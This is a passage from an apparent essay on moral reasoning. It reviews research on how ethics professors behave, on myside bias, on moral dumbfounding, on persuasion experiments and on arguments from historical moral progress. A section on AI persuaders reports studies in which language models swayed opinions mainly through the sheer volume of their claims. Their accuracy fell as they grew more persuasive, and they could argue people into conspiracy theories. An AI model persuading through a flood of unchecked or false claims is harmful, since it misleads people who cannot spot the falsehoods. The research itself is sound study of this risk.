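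Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still suspect that the order of the cases would not affect the judgments of someone who had written the leading papers on trolley problems, but they have not found a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

### How ethics professors behave

Other studies have looked at what moral philosophers do. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, mention several of their earlier findings. When they asked philosophers at a conference about colleagues who specialised in ethics, most rated them no better behaved than colleagues in other areas of philosophy. Ethics books also seem to go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books. (Environmental ethicists, at least, left less rubbish behind in their conference rooms.)

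In 2009 the researchers surveyed professors in five American states. Of those contacted, 58 per cent replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. The researchers asked them how good or bad various acts were, and then whether they did them. They also checked voting records and sent emails that appeared to come from students, to see who answered.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
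|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Said it is bad not to be registered as an organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Were registered as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Said a typical professor should give some income to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
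| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Average replies to three student emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists often held stricter views, but they didn't behave noticeably better. When Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each person a point for good conduct on each of seven matters, the three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5. They also told half the professors they would donate $10 to charity if the professor completed the survey. The offer raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59 to 67 per cent, but 59 per cent of ethicists replied with or without it.

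Some professors probably overstated how well they behaved. Of those who said they ate meat once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the evening before, when at most about 14 per cent would have if their answers were accurate. But the groups seem to have overstated to a similar extent, and ethicists also did no better on the voting records and student emails, which didn't depend on anyone's honesty.

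The comparison assumes that ethicists were otherwise much like their colleagues. If people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, studying it could have improved their behavior, but only to average. The comparison also covers everyday duties such as voting and phoning one's mother, where working out what to do is rarely the hard part.

Reasoning might make more difference at the extremes of moral behavior. McAuliffe and McCullough cite a study in which skill in moral reasoning distinguished some winners of awards for a lifetime of helping others. They also report that offenders who score lower on tests of moral reasoning are more likely to reoffend. However, in the research they cite on people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust, values set rescuers apart from bystanders. Rescuers were more likely to have grown up with an ethic of care for everyone and less likely to accept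 an ethic of obedience.

The first two rows of the table are the most interesting for the question of moral truth. Philosophers, especially ethicists, were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat. Among men alone, 50 per cent of ethicists, 39 per cent of other philosophers and 14 per cent of other professors condemned it, so the gap isn't due to the number of women in each group. Maya could take this as a sign that moral reasoning leads people to the truth about animals. Tom could say that people who worry about animals are more likely to go into ethics, or that ethicists pick up the view from each other. Researchers could rule out his first explanation only by choosing at random who studies the subject, as in an experiment with a class on the ethics of meat.

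The rows also count against the idea that skilled reasoners merely justify what they want to do. An ethicist who likes meat has a motive to look for an argument that eating it is fine, and the skill to find one. Yet among the ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27 per cent had eaten it the evening before. They had reached, or at least kept, a conclusion that condemned their own behaviour. This shows that reasoning can resist self-interest, though it doesn't show how often.

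Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, and on some they and other philosophers held more lenient views than their colleagues. The exception was vegetarianism. Ethicists held stricter views on eating meat and also ate less of it. One possible reason is that giving up meat has become fairly easy. About 30 per cent of the German-speaking ethicists ate no meat from mammals, about the same share as in America, but the European professors as a whole ate less of it than the Americans. This difference between the two samples was larger than the differences between ethicists and their colleagues, so a professor's surroundings may affect what she eats more than her speciality does.

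### Whether ability serves bias

When people want a particular answer, intelligence might help them judge it fairly or help them argue for it. In 2013, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the evidence on myside bias, which they define as the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test ideas in ways that favour one's existing opinions. They concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

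One of Stanovich and West's experiments resembles a test of Sidgwick's fairness axiom. They told some American students about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and asked whether the United States should ban it. Other students read about an equally dangerous American car and were asked whether Germany should ban it. Students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with higher cognitive ability showed the same preference as the rest. But each student read only one version. If they had seen both, the more able students might have noticed the double standard more quickly. Intelligence may help people fix an inconsistency that someone points out without making them more likely to look for one.

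Dan Kahan and his colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion. In a study published in 2017, they gave 1,111 Americans a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers, and then a table of results to interpret. One version was about a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of patients who used the cream got better, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't, which suggests that the cream did harm. The cream can seem to work because 223, the number of patients who used it and got better, is by far the largest number. But more patients used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. Most people got this wrong, though more numerate people were more likely to get it right.

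Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured the ban for some and counted against it for others. With this table, the more numerate participants did better than the less numerate mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate did.

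Kahan argues that people who like the answer that seems right at first glance stop there, whatever their ability, while people who dislike it look harder for a mistake, and the numerate ones find it. If so, intelligence has the effect shown in the last row of the earlier illustration, where reasoning reduces random error but increases bias.

A larger study in 2023 did not confirm this. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand gave a nationally representative sample of Americans similar tables on five contentious political issues. People were again more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. But more numerate people were more accurate whether they liked the answer or not, and numeracy was not associated with the size of the political bias. This result agrees with Stanovich's conclusion, and it deserves more weight than the earlier one because the sample was larger.

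These tables test how well people read factual evidence, not how well they judge the importance of a pig's suffering. But moral disputes usually include factual questions that a table could help answer, such as whether hens die more often in cages or in barns. On this evidence, a Tom who was better with numbers would misread the table less often, but he would still misread it more often when it favoured Maya than when it favoured him.

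## Experiments on what changes people's moral views

A campaigner who wants Tom to stop buying factory-farmed chicken could give him the soundest argument she knows or appeal to what he already cares about. Experiments that compare the two approaches test the causal claim that the quality of the reasons has little effect on people's moral views.

If people respond to reasons, a good argument should change more minds than a bad one for the same conclusion, at least when people have time to think. If moral argument works only by appealing to people's values, how well the message fits the audience's values should matter more than whether the argument is sound. These predictions can be hard to separate, because a sound argument has to start from something the listener accepts, so it will often appeal to the listener's values too. Researchers also have to decide which arguments count as good,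 and others may disagree.

### Haidt's model and moral dumbfounding

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. On this model, someone who hears about an act quickly feels that it is right or wrong, and this feeling produces her judgement. She usually reasons afterwards, to find support for it, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. Haidt thought that people occasionally reason their way to a new judgement alone, but more often change their minds because of others. A friend's argument may make a case feel different, or a person may adopt a view because her friends hold it. Arguments can therefore change people's moral views on this model, but mainly by giving them new intuitions.

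Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which means sticking to a moral judgement without being able to give any reason for it. In his story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asks students whether this was all right and challenges every objection, for example by pointing out the contraception when a student mentions birth defects.

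Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20 per cent of Haidt's 31 students approved at the start of the interview and 32 per cent at the end. Many of the others eventually said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had good reasons and that the interviewer had ruled them out. They first asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable they found parts of the story. These students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would come of it (20).

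The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that the act had caused no harm and would cause none. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed that the siblings or people close to them would suffer. When the researchers asked 17 of them why they had dropped their earlier reasons, all 17 admitted that they shouldn't have. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

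In a third study, the researchers looked for students who really had no reason to disapprove. Only 14 of the 53 students both believed that the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts are never wrong. Four of these had still said the act was not all right, so the researchers interviewed them. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harmless acts, a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, and the fourth remained dumbfounded.

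This is a strong criticism of the original interviews, but the study can't establish that dumbfounding is as rare as "one in 53". The researchers excluded anyone who thought that breaking an established moral norm was wrong in itself. They count "incest is wrong" as a reason because a verdict about Julie and Mark follows from it. Haidt could say that a student who offers only this reason has repeated her verdict in more general terms.

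The students may also have believed in the harm *because* they thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a wrong are quick to infer that somebody was hurt. A student might recoil from the story, conclude that the siblings will regret it, and then sincerely give this as her reason. That is roughly the order of events in Haidt's model. But once the researchers accounted for students' beliefs about the siblings' relationship, disgust no longer predicted who disapproved. This counts against Haidt's view that a flash of revulsion drives the judgement.

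According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and a colleague also found that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts or their willingness to revise them. Finding reasons seems to take an effort that reaching the verdict does not. But a person who can't give her reasons on demand may still have some, just as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule.

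### Strong and weak arguments

The most direct way to test whether argument quality matters is to give some people a good argument and others a bad one for the same conclusion. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene did this with the story of the siblings. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so that disgust is a poor guide when the couple used contraception. (De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue against partiality in much the same way.) The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world.

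When participants had to answer at once, it made little difference which argument they had read. When they had time to think first, those who had read the strong argument were more accepting of what Julie and Mark did. If reliable, this result would suggest that reasoning can overcome a powerful feeling within a few minutes.

But the original result may not be reliable. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students. Half the students had two minutes to reflect and half had none. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, whether or not students had time to reflect. The replications deserve more weight than the original because their samples were much larger and the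 researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance.

These results remove what had looked like good evidence that a short period of reflection helps people tell strong moral arguments from weak ones. They don't show that good arguments never matter. Incest is a hard test, because few people will give up their view of it after reading one paragraph.

Paxton and colleagues also found that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working through puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this result. Kara-Yakoubian's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) describes a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. So it is doubtful that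 reflection alone pushes people towards utilitarian conclusions.

### Classes on meat and appeals for charity

Students in a university class spend more time with an argument than participants did in any of these experiments. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read a philosophy article, had the option to watch a related video, and discussed the topic in small groups for 50 minutes.

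Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also looked at students' campus dining-card purchases. In an early report by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019), covering 5,981 purchases by 476 students, the share of purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

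A drop of that size means that about one meat purchase in seven was replaced by a vegetarian one. The students didn't know anyone would look at their purchases, so they can't have been choosing their food to please their teachers. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* cites Cokelet as saying that this is evidence that reason can be in control for some people.

Reasoning may not have been the only cause of the change, because the students could also watch a video and talk to classmates who were changing their minds. They might have cut down on meat because the video upset them or because they wanted to fit in. According to Scientific American, the researchers chose the topic partly because students' opinions about meat vary a lot and are unstable. The same class might therefore do less to change a settled opinion. The results offer slight evidence of this, since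 the students who had studied charity answered a question about charitable giving much as those who had studied meat did.

In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Most people accept that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason for the pain that factory farms cause. Half the students also watched a campaign video with footage from inside the farms. A summary of the same name by Faunalytics, a group that does research for animal charities, reports that students thought worse of factory farming afterwards, pledged to eat more plant-based food and bought less meat in the dining hall. A comparison group of 226 students who had not had the class, and who made 5,033 purchases,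 bought meat as often as before.

Other researchers have tested arguments for giving to charity, with mixed results. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey found that a moving story about a child in need increased donations but a philosophical argument did not. Matthew Lindauer, Singer and others found that an argument did increase donations in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). They used Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond should make a similar sacrifice for a child far away. They added that evolution explains why nearby victims move us more, so this feeling is not evidence that distant ones matter less.

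Other participants saw a picture of one needy child instead. Both appeals increased donations, with no significant difference between them, and combining them did not work significantly better than using one. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman later held a contest to find an argument that would get people to donate, and Lindauer and Singer won. People who read the winning entry gave about 50% more than a control group, but the entry describes how an eye infection blinds people in poor countries, so its logic may not be the only reason they gave more.

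These results count against Kuhn's suggestion that perhaps all successful moral arguments work by non-logical means. But they don't show that people changed what they gave or ate because the arguments were *sound*. None of the studies included an equally vivid class or appeal based on a bad argument, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the quality of the reasoning.

### Moral reframing and conversations with canvassers

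Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have tested what they call moral reframing, which means appealing to the audience's own values. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they found that American conservatives were more willing to support same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness and equality. Liberals were more willing to support military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people overcome disadvantage.

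People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals did no better. Most people seem to give the reasons that they themselves find convincing, even when trying to persuade someone else.

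Reframing fits the prediction that values matter, but a reframed argument may also be a better one by the listener's own standards. Someone who cares a lot about patriotism has a reason to want to know whether gay couples are patriotic. Similarly, Maya could tell a conservative neighbour that factory farming has driven families off land they had farmed for generations. If this is true and he cares about it, she has given him a relevant reason he might have missed, even though it isn't the one that persuaded her. She would be misleading him only if the claim were false or she let him think it was her own reason.

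Personal conversation can also change people's views when argument alone does not. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters. In one experiment, on immigration, some canvassers only gave arguments, while others also told a story about an immigrant, asked voters about their own experiences and listened without judging them. The arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations with stories made voters less hostile to unauthorised immigrants, and the change lasted at least four months.

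The effect was small, 0.08 of a standard deviation. If we picked one voter who had had such a conversation and one who hadn't, the first would have the more welcoming attitude about 52 times in 100. It is also hard to say that the stories bypassed reason. A voter who remembers being treated as an outsider, and then hears about an immigrant in the same position, has the premises for an argument from consistency, much like Maya's remark about Tom's dog. She also learns something about what it is like to be an immigrant, just as the cold man in Stevenson's example might learn something about hunger.

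### AI persuaders

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested several methods of persuasion by having 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade the participant to accept a particular stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The issues were policy questions such as immigration and taxation, so opinions about them mix moral judgements with factual beliefs.

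The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The basic instruction, just to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points on average, while an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to use moral reframing, or to talk like Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, moved people less than the basic one.

This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, because a method can work even if it works less well than a free choice of methods. A canvasser who shares a painful memory in person may also have an influence that a chatbot lacks. But the result is surprising if persuasion depends mostly on values. Tailoring messages to the individual also made little difference, adding at most about half a point on average. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable factual claims the model made.

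In a second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders on ten policy issues. The persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Many later trained against the AI that had beaten them and then tried again.

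| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | about the same as the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

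The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead. In most conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a separate study in which adding good, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. If that is right, the stories may have mattered more than the listening in Kalla and Broockman's experiment.

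The advantage also held for donations. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. But neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people the same choice again about four and a half months later.

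Opinions on the policy issues mostly drifted back as well. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation can therefore substantially change what people say about an issue without changing their outlook for long.

### Whether skill at persuading grows apart from truth

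Fact-filled conversations succeeded in persuading people, but people didn't seem to care much whether the facts were true. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that people respond to reasons than it first appears. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

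So neither prediction fits these results well. If argument only moves values, appeals to values should have been the most persuasive, and they weren't. But soundness doesn't explain what persuaded people either, since an argument with false premises is unsound. People responded to arguments that looked well supported. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each extra claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of points as a sign of how strong the case is. The second is compatible with careful thinking, while the third would mean that people weren't really assessing the arguments at all. The data don't show which is right.

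The 2025 experiments give some reason to fear that AI becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that if they combined the most persuasive models and methods, about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation.

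But the errors don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that additional false ones helped. The errors more likely occur because models run out of good evidence and keep making claims. In the 2026 experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

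A speaker can therefore become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, though persuasion doesn't require dishonesty. Whether a persuasive speaker brings people closer to the truth depends mostly on the speaker. With one of these systems, Stevenson's munitions maker could present dozens of claims in favour of war in fifteen minutes, and his listeners would be unlikely to notice which were false. A campaigner for peace could do the same. So a change of mind in such a conversation is poor evidence that the person has heard a good argument.

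### Whether people think there is a right answer

The purpose claim about persuasion was that people argue to win, not to find out what is right. But people who argue to win may still think there is a right answer. In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity* (2017), Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe, Brent Strickland and Frank Keil paired people who disagreed about a controversial issue, such as abortion, and had them discuss it online. They told some pairs to argue to win and others to argue to learn from each other. Afterwards, those who had argued to win were more inclined than the others to say that there was an objective truth about the issue.

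Someone trying to win an argument has to treat the other side's view as a mistake, but someone trying to understand that view may begin to see how a person could reasonably hold it. Neither attitude is a discovery about ethics. If Tom and Maya argue bitterly about factory farming, they may both leave convinced that there is one right answer. If they argue in a friendly way, they may decide that it all depends on your point of view. In either case, the tone of the argument may have influenced their conclusion.

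Philosophers often assume that ordinary people are moral realists. The forum post *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality* describes Joshua Greene's PhD thesis of the same name. Greene, who later worked with Paxton on the Julie and Mark experiments, claimed that many people, probably most, believe their own moral views are objectively true and that anyone who disagrees has made a mistake of logic or fact.

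Surveys by the philosopher Thomas Pölzler and the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright cast doubt on this. Earlier surveys often asked whether two people who disagree about a moral question could both be right, but participants may have thought they were being asked something else, such as how certain anyone can be. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Pölzler and Wright explained the different views to participants and checked that they understood them before asking which was correct. Most answers favoured some form of anti-realism, such as the view that moral truth depends on the individual or the culture. Many people also gave different kinds of answer about different moral issues.

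In another study from the same year, however, Pölzler and Wright found that people mostly rejected emotivism, the idea that moral sentences only express feelings and don't say anything that could be true. Expressivists can reply that people are often bad at describing how their own words work. But expressivists' claim about meaning is a claim about how people use moral words, so their theory would have an advantage if competent speakers recognised their own usage in it, and in this study they mostly did not.

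Some realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, so we should presume that it is until someone shows otherwise. They lose that presumption if morality doesn't seem objective to most people. The other arguments for realism would be unaffected, since most people could be wrong about the status of morality, as they could be about the status of numbers.

### From persuasion to truth

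Values, stories and the number of claims all affect people's moral opinions, and there is only limited evidence that soundness has an effect of its own. People behave much the same way in disputes that plainly have a right answer, so these findings don't show that moral disputes lack one. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* lists a study, since replicated, in which people's existing beliefs affected their ratings of everyday arguments more than the arguments' actual quality did. In the replication, people still rated good arguments above inconsistent ones. Americans likewise misread tables more often when the correct answer went against their politics.

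Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. Suppose one system persuades Tom that the Moon landings were faked, and a week later another persuades him that they were real. Whether astronauts landed on the Moon doesn't depend on what Tom believes. Likewise, if there is a fact about how we should treat pigs, it doesn't disappear because people can be persuaded either way.

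The comparison has a limit, because no source lists the correct answers to moral questions. Hackenburg and colleagues could check a persuader's claims about, say, hospital waiting lists against published sources, but they could not check people's final opinions this way.

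## Moral change in history as evidence

The persuasion experiments followed people for months at most. Over centuries, societies have changed their minds about slavery, torture and who should vote. Huemer (2016) argues in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* that these changes are evidence for moral realism.

### The argument from convergence

Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, which Aristotle defended and the Bible regulated, is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer describes the common direction of these changes as liberal, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion.

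Huemer thinks the shift toward liberal values can't be chance, because attitudes on many separate issues have moved for centuries, nearly everywhere, in directions that fit together. The shift was also too fast for natural selection to explain. The decline of racism in the 1960s, for example, wasn't genetic. Historians can give each change its own explanation, such as that slavery suited farming economies better than industrial ones, but separate explanations leave it a coincidence that people came to glorify war less and women won the vote in the same period. Huemer concludes that people have slowly been discovering that liberalism is correct, much as societies with different creation stories came to agree on the age of the Earth.

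Huemer thinks intelligence helps explain how moral change happens. In his account, few people can break completely with the values around them, but at any time some are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They move opinion a little, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks that recognizing a society's errors takes intelligence and reflectiveness, which also help people become writers, professors and leaders, so reformers tend to have more influence than their opponents.

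If he is right, reflection has reduced a bias that nearly everyone shared, which Street doubted it could do. But clever and influential reformers have also reinforced bias. In the early twentieth century, many scientists and progressive politicians supported eugenics, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they had promoted. Huemer can call this a detour, since opinion later turned against it, but he would need grounds for doing so that don't depend only on our current values.

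### Wealth and the view from 1750

The best-known rival explanation is that people's values change as their societies get richer. Huemer objects that humans have not had time to evolve adaptations to life in rich societies, and that the rich aristocrats of the past were not liberal.

The economist Robin Hanson answers both points in *Testing Moral Progress*. National values differ in two main ways, one of which correlates closely with national wealth. Richer countries have more of the values Huemer wants to explain, and countries gain more of them as they grow richer. But richer people within a country don't hold these values more than their neighbours do, so the illiberal aristocrats are no objection. Similarly, people in rich countries have far fewer children than people in poor ones, though rich and poor people in the same country may have about the same number. The change in values also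 needn't help anyone reproduce, since it could be a side effect of how human minds respond to prosperity.

Hanson adds that news of a moral discovery should spread around the world, so discovery can't explain much of why countries differ today, whereas wealth can. He also argues that rational learners' views shouldn't move steadily in one direction, because anyone who could foresee the next change would make it now. This objection is weaker, because Huemer describes reformers as biased people who can manage only small steps.

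Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) takes up Hanson's explanation. Its sceptic, Berenice, observes that important people from France to Nigeria now wear ties, and that clothes have become plainer since Louis XIV. Nobody concludes from this that there is an objectively correct way to dress. Plain clothes came into fashion because industry made finery affordable, so wearing it no longer showed wealth.

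Berenice suggests that circumstances might change people's morals. Fear of disease may make people more concerned with purity and more hostile to strangers, in which case antibiotics would make them more tolerant. She thinks temptation matters too. The American South could grow cotton and developed an elaborate defence of slavery, while the North, which couldn't, found it easier to be principled. She expects that once someone invents "vatburgers", people will suddenly respect animal rights. In that case, Tom's grandchildren might agree with Maya about factory farming only because they no longer had to give anything up to do so.

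She also points out that Europeans had been building colonies since about 1450. If Huemer had been writing in 1750, he would probably have concluded that colonialism was a moral truth. The Atlantic slave trade was also still growing then.

The dialogue quotes a "response" from Huemer, but the quotation is a passage about wealth and genes from his original paper and does not deal with 1750. The paper does suggest an answer, because Huemer counts the belief that it is good for one's own society to conquer others among those that look like products of bias. Conquerors had always thought conquest glorious, so the Europeans of 1750 had no new moral idea, only better ships and guns. The people they conquered did not come to agree with them. This is a good answer about colonialism, but an observer in 1750 could have argued in a similar way that Christianity and commerce were spreading because they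 were right, and might have dismissed the exceptions as bias.

Berenice concedes that concern about harm may always have been the value that would prevail if disease, poverty and temptation did not interfere. This is close to Huemer's account of biases falling away, but his account also requires that the remaining value be true, not just the strongest one people have.

### Power, imitation and hindsight

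*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) explains the trend mainly by self-interest and empathy. Most people have never liked being bullied by the powerful. The paper cites evidence that nomadic hunter-gatherers stopped any man from giving orders to another, and that harsh hierarchies came with settled farming. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to older habits, which became possible when ordinary people gained enough power to demand better treatment. Peaceful societies then made people more sensitive to violence and readier to sympathise with others.

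This explains why the American colonists demanded liberty for themselves and left slavery in place. It also predicts slower progress where the people who would benefit have no power. Cofnas notes that the United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely voters called this too much and 6 per cent too little. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for people's growing concern for animals, which can't protest. Cofnas can appeal to empathy, but a realist may reply that empathy is how we notice moral facts, which reopens the dispute about evolutionary debunking.

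Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks this argument has a gap, and favours a form of realism based on rational self-interest. If moral truths concern what it is rational for self-interested people to accept, pursuing self-interest could lead people towards them. This would not defend Huemer's own view, on which people grasp moral truths by intuition.

Countries also influence each other through trade, imitation and force. Cofnas quotes Hopster's suggestion that societies which depend on each other for goods and information will come to share a moral outlook, and that this outlook is now fairly liberal partly by accident. Berenice makes a similar point about India, whose parliament and bill of rights were influenced by Britain's. If a hundred countries copied their values from a few powerful ones, we can't count each country as independent evidence.

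Hindsight can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose attitudes on many unconnected issues each move one step up or down at random every century. Our attitudes would typically differ by one step from those of a century ago, two steps from those of four centuries ago and three steps from those of nine centuries ago. People in any century would look back and see attitudes getting gradually closer to their own. Hanson suggests in *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* that most apparent progress comes either from this kind of drift or from our getting richer and safer.

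Huemer says that separate societies have become more alike morally, which drift would not cause. Hanson sees plenty of change, but doubts that moral opinion varies less around the world than it did thousands of years ago. This is hard to settle because we have no good surveys of moral opinion in ancient societies.

### The moral Flynn effect

Steven Pinker proposed a more direct link with intelligence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning, such as saying what two things have in common. Pinker suggested that people who were better at abstract reasoning also became better at stepping outside their own point of view, and he called the result a moral Flynn effect.

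Flynn recalled that when he and his brother asked their father how he would feel if he woke up black, their father said it was a stupid question because nobody had ever woken up black. A person who won't consider hypothetical cases can't follow Hare's argument about the debtor, or ask what life would be like as a pig.

Pinker cited evidence that more intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more in some laboratory games, and that countries with higher test scores in the 1960s later became more democratic. He also relied on Deary, Batty and Gale's study of British children, but the Minnesota findings about college make that study look like weaker support.

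The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Several European states abolished judicial torture in the eighteenth century, and Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, a century before the first modern intelligence test. Test scores later rose in many countries during the decades that included both world wars and the Holocaust. Pinker applied the explanation mainly to the period after 1945 and gave more credit for the earlier reforms to books and the spread of literacy. That is reasonable, but it means that rising test scores can't explain most of the trend Huemer describes.

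In some countries the gains have reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the generation born around 1975 and then fell. The fall also appeared between older and younger brothers, so changes in which families had children can't explain it. Yet Norwegians kept becoming more accepting of gay people, and Norway legalized same-sex marriage in 2009. A defender of Pinker could say that discovering a moral principle takes high intelligence but learning it at school afterwards doesn't. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would no longer predict any moral change when scores fall.

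### Why Britain turned against slavery

Argument certainly played some part in abolition. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, appealed to the golden rule in a written protest against slavery. But the Quakers of Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. If the argument was good enough to convince them, something besides its quality probably had to change during those 88 years.

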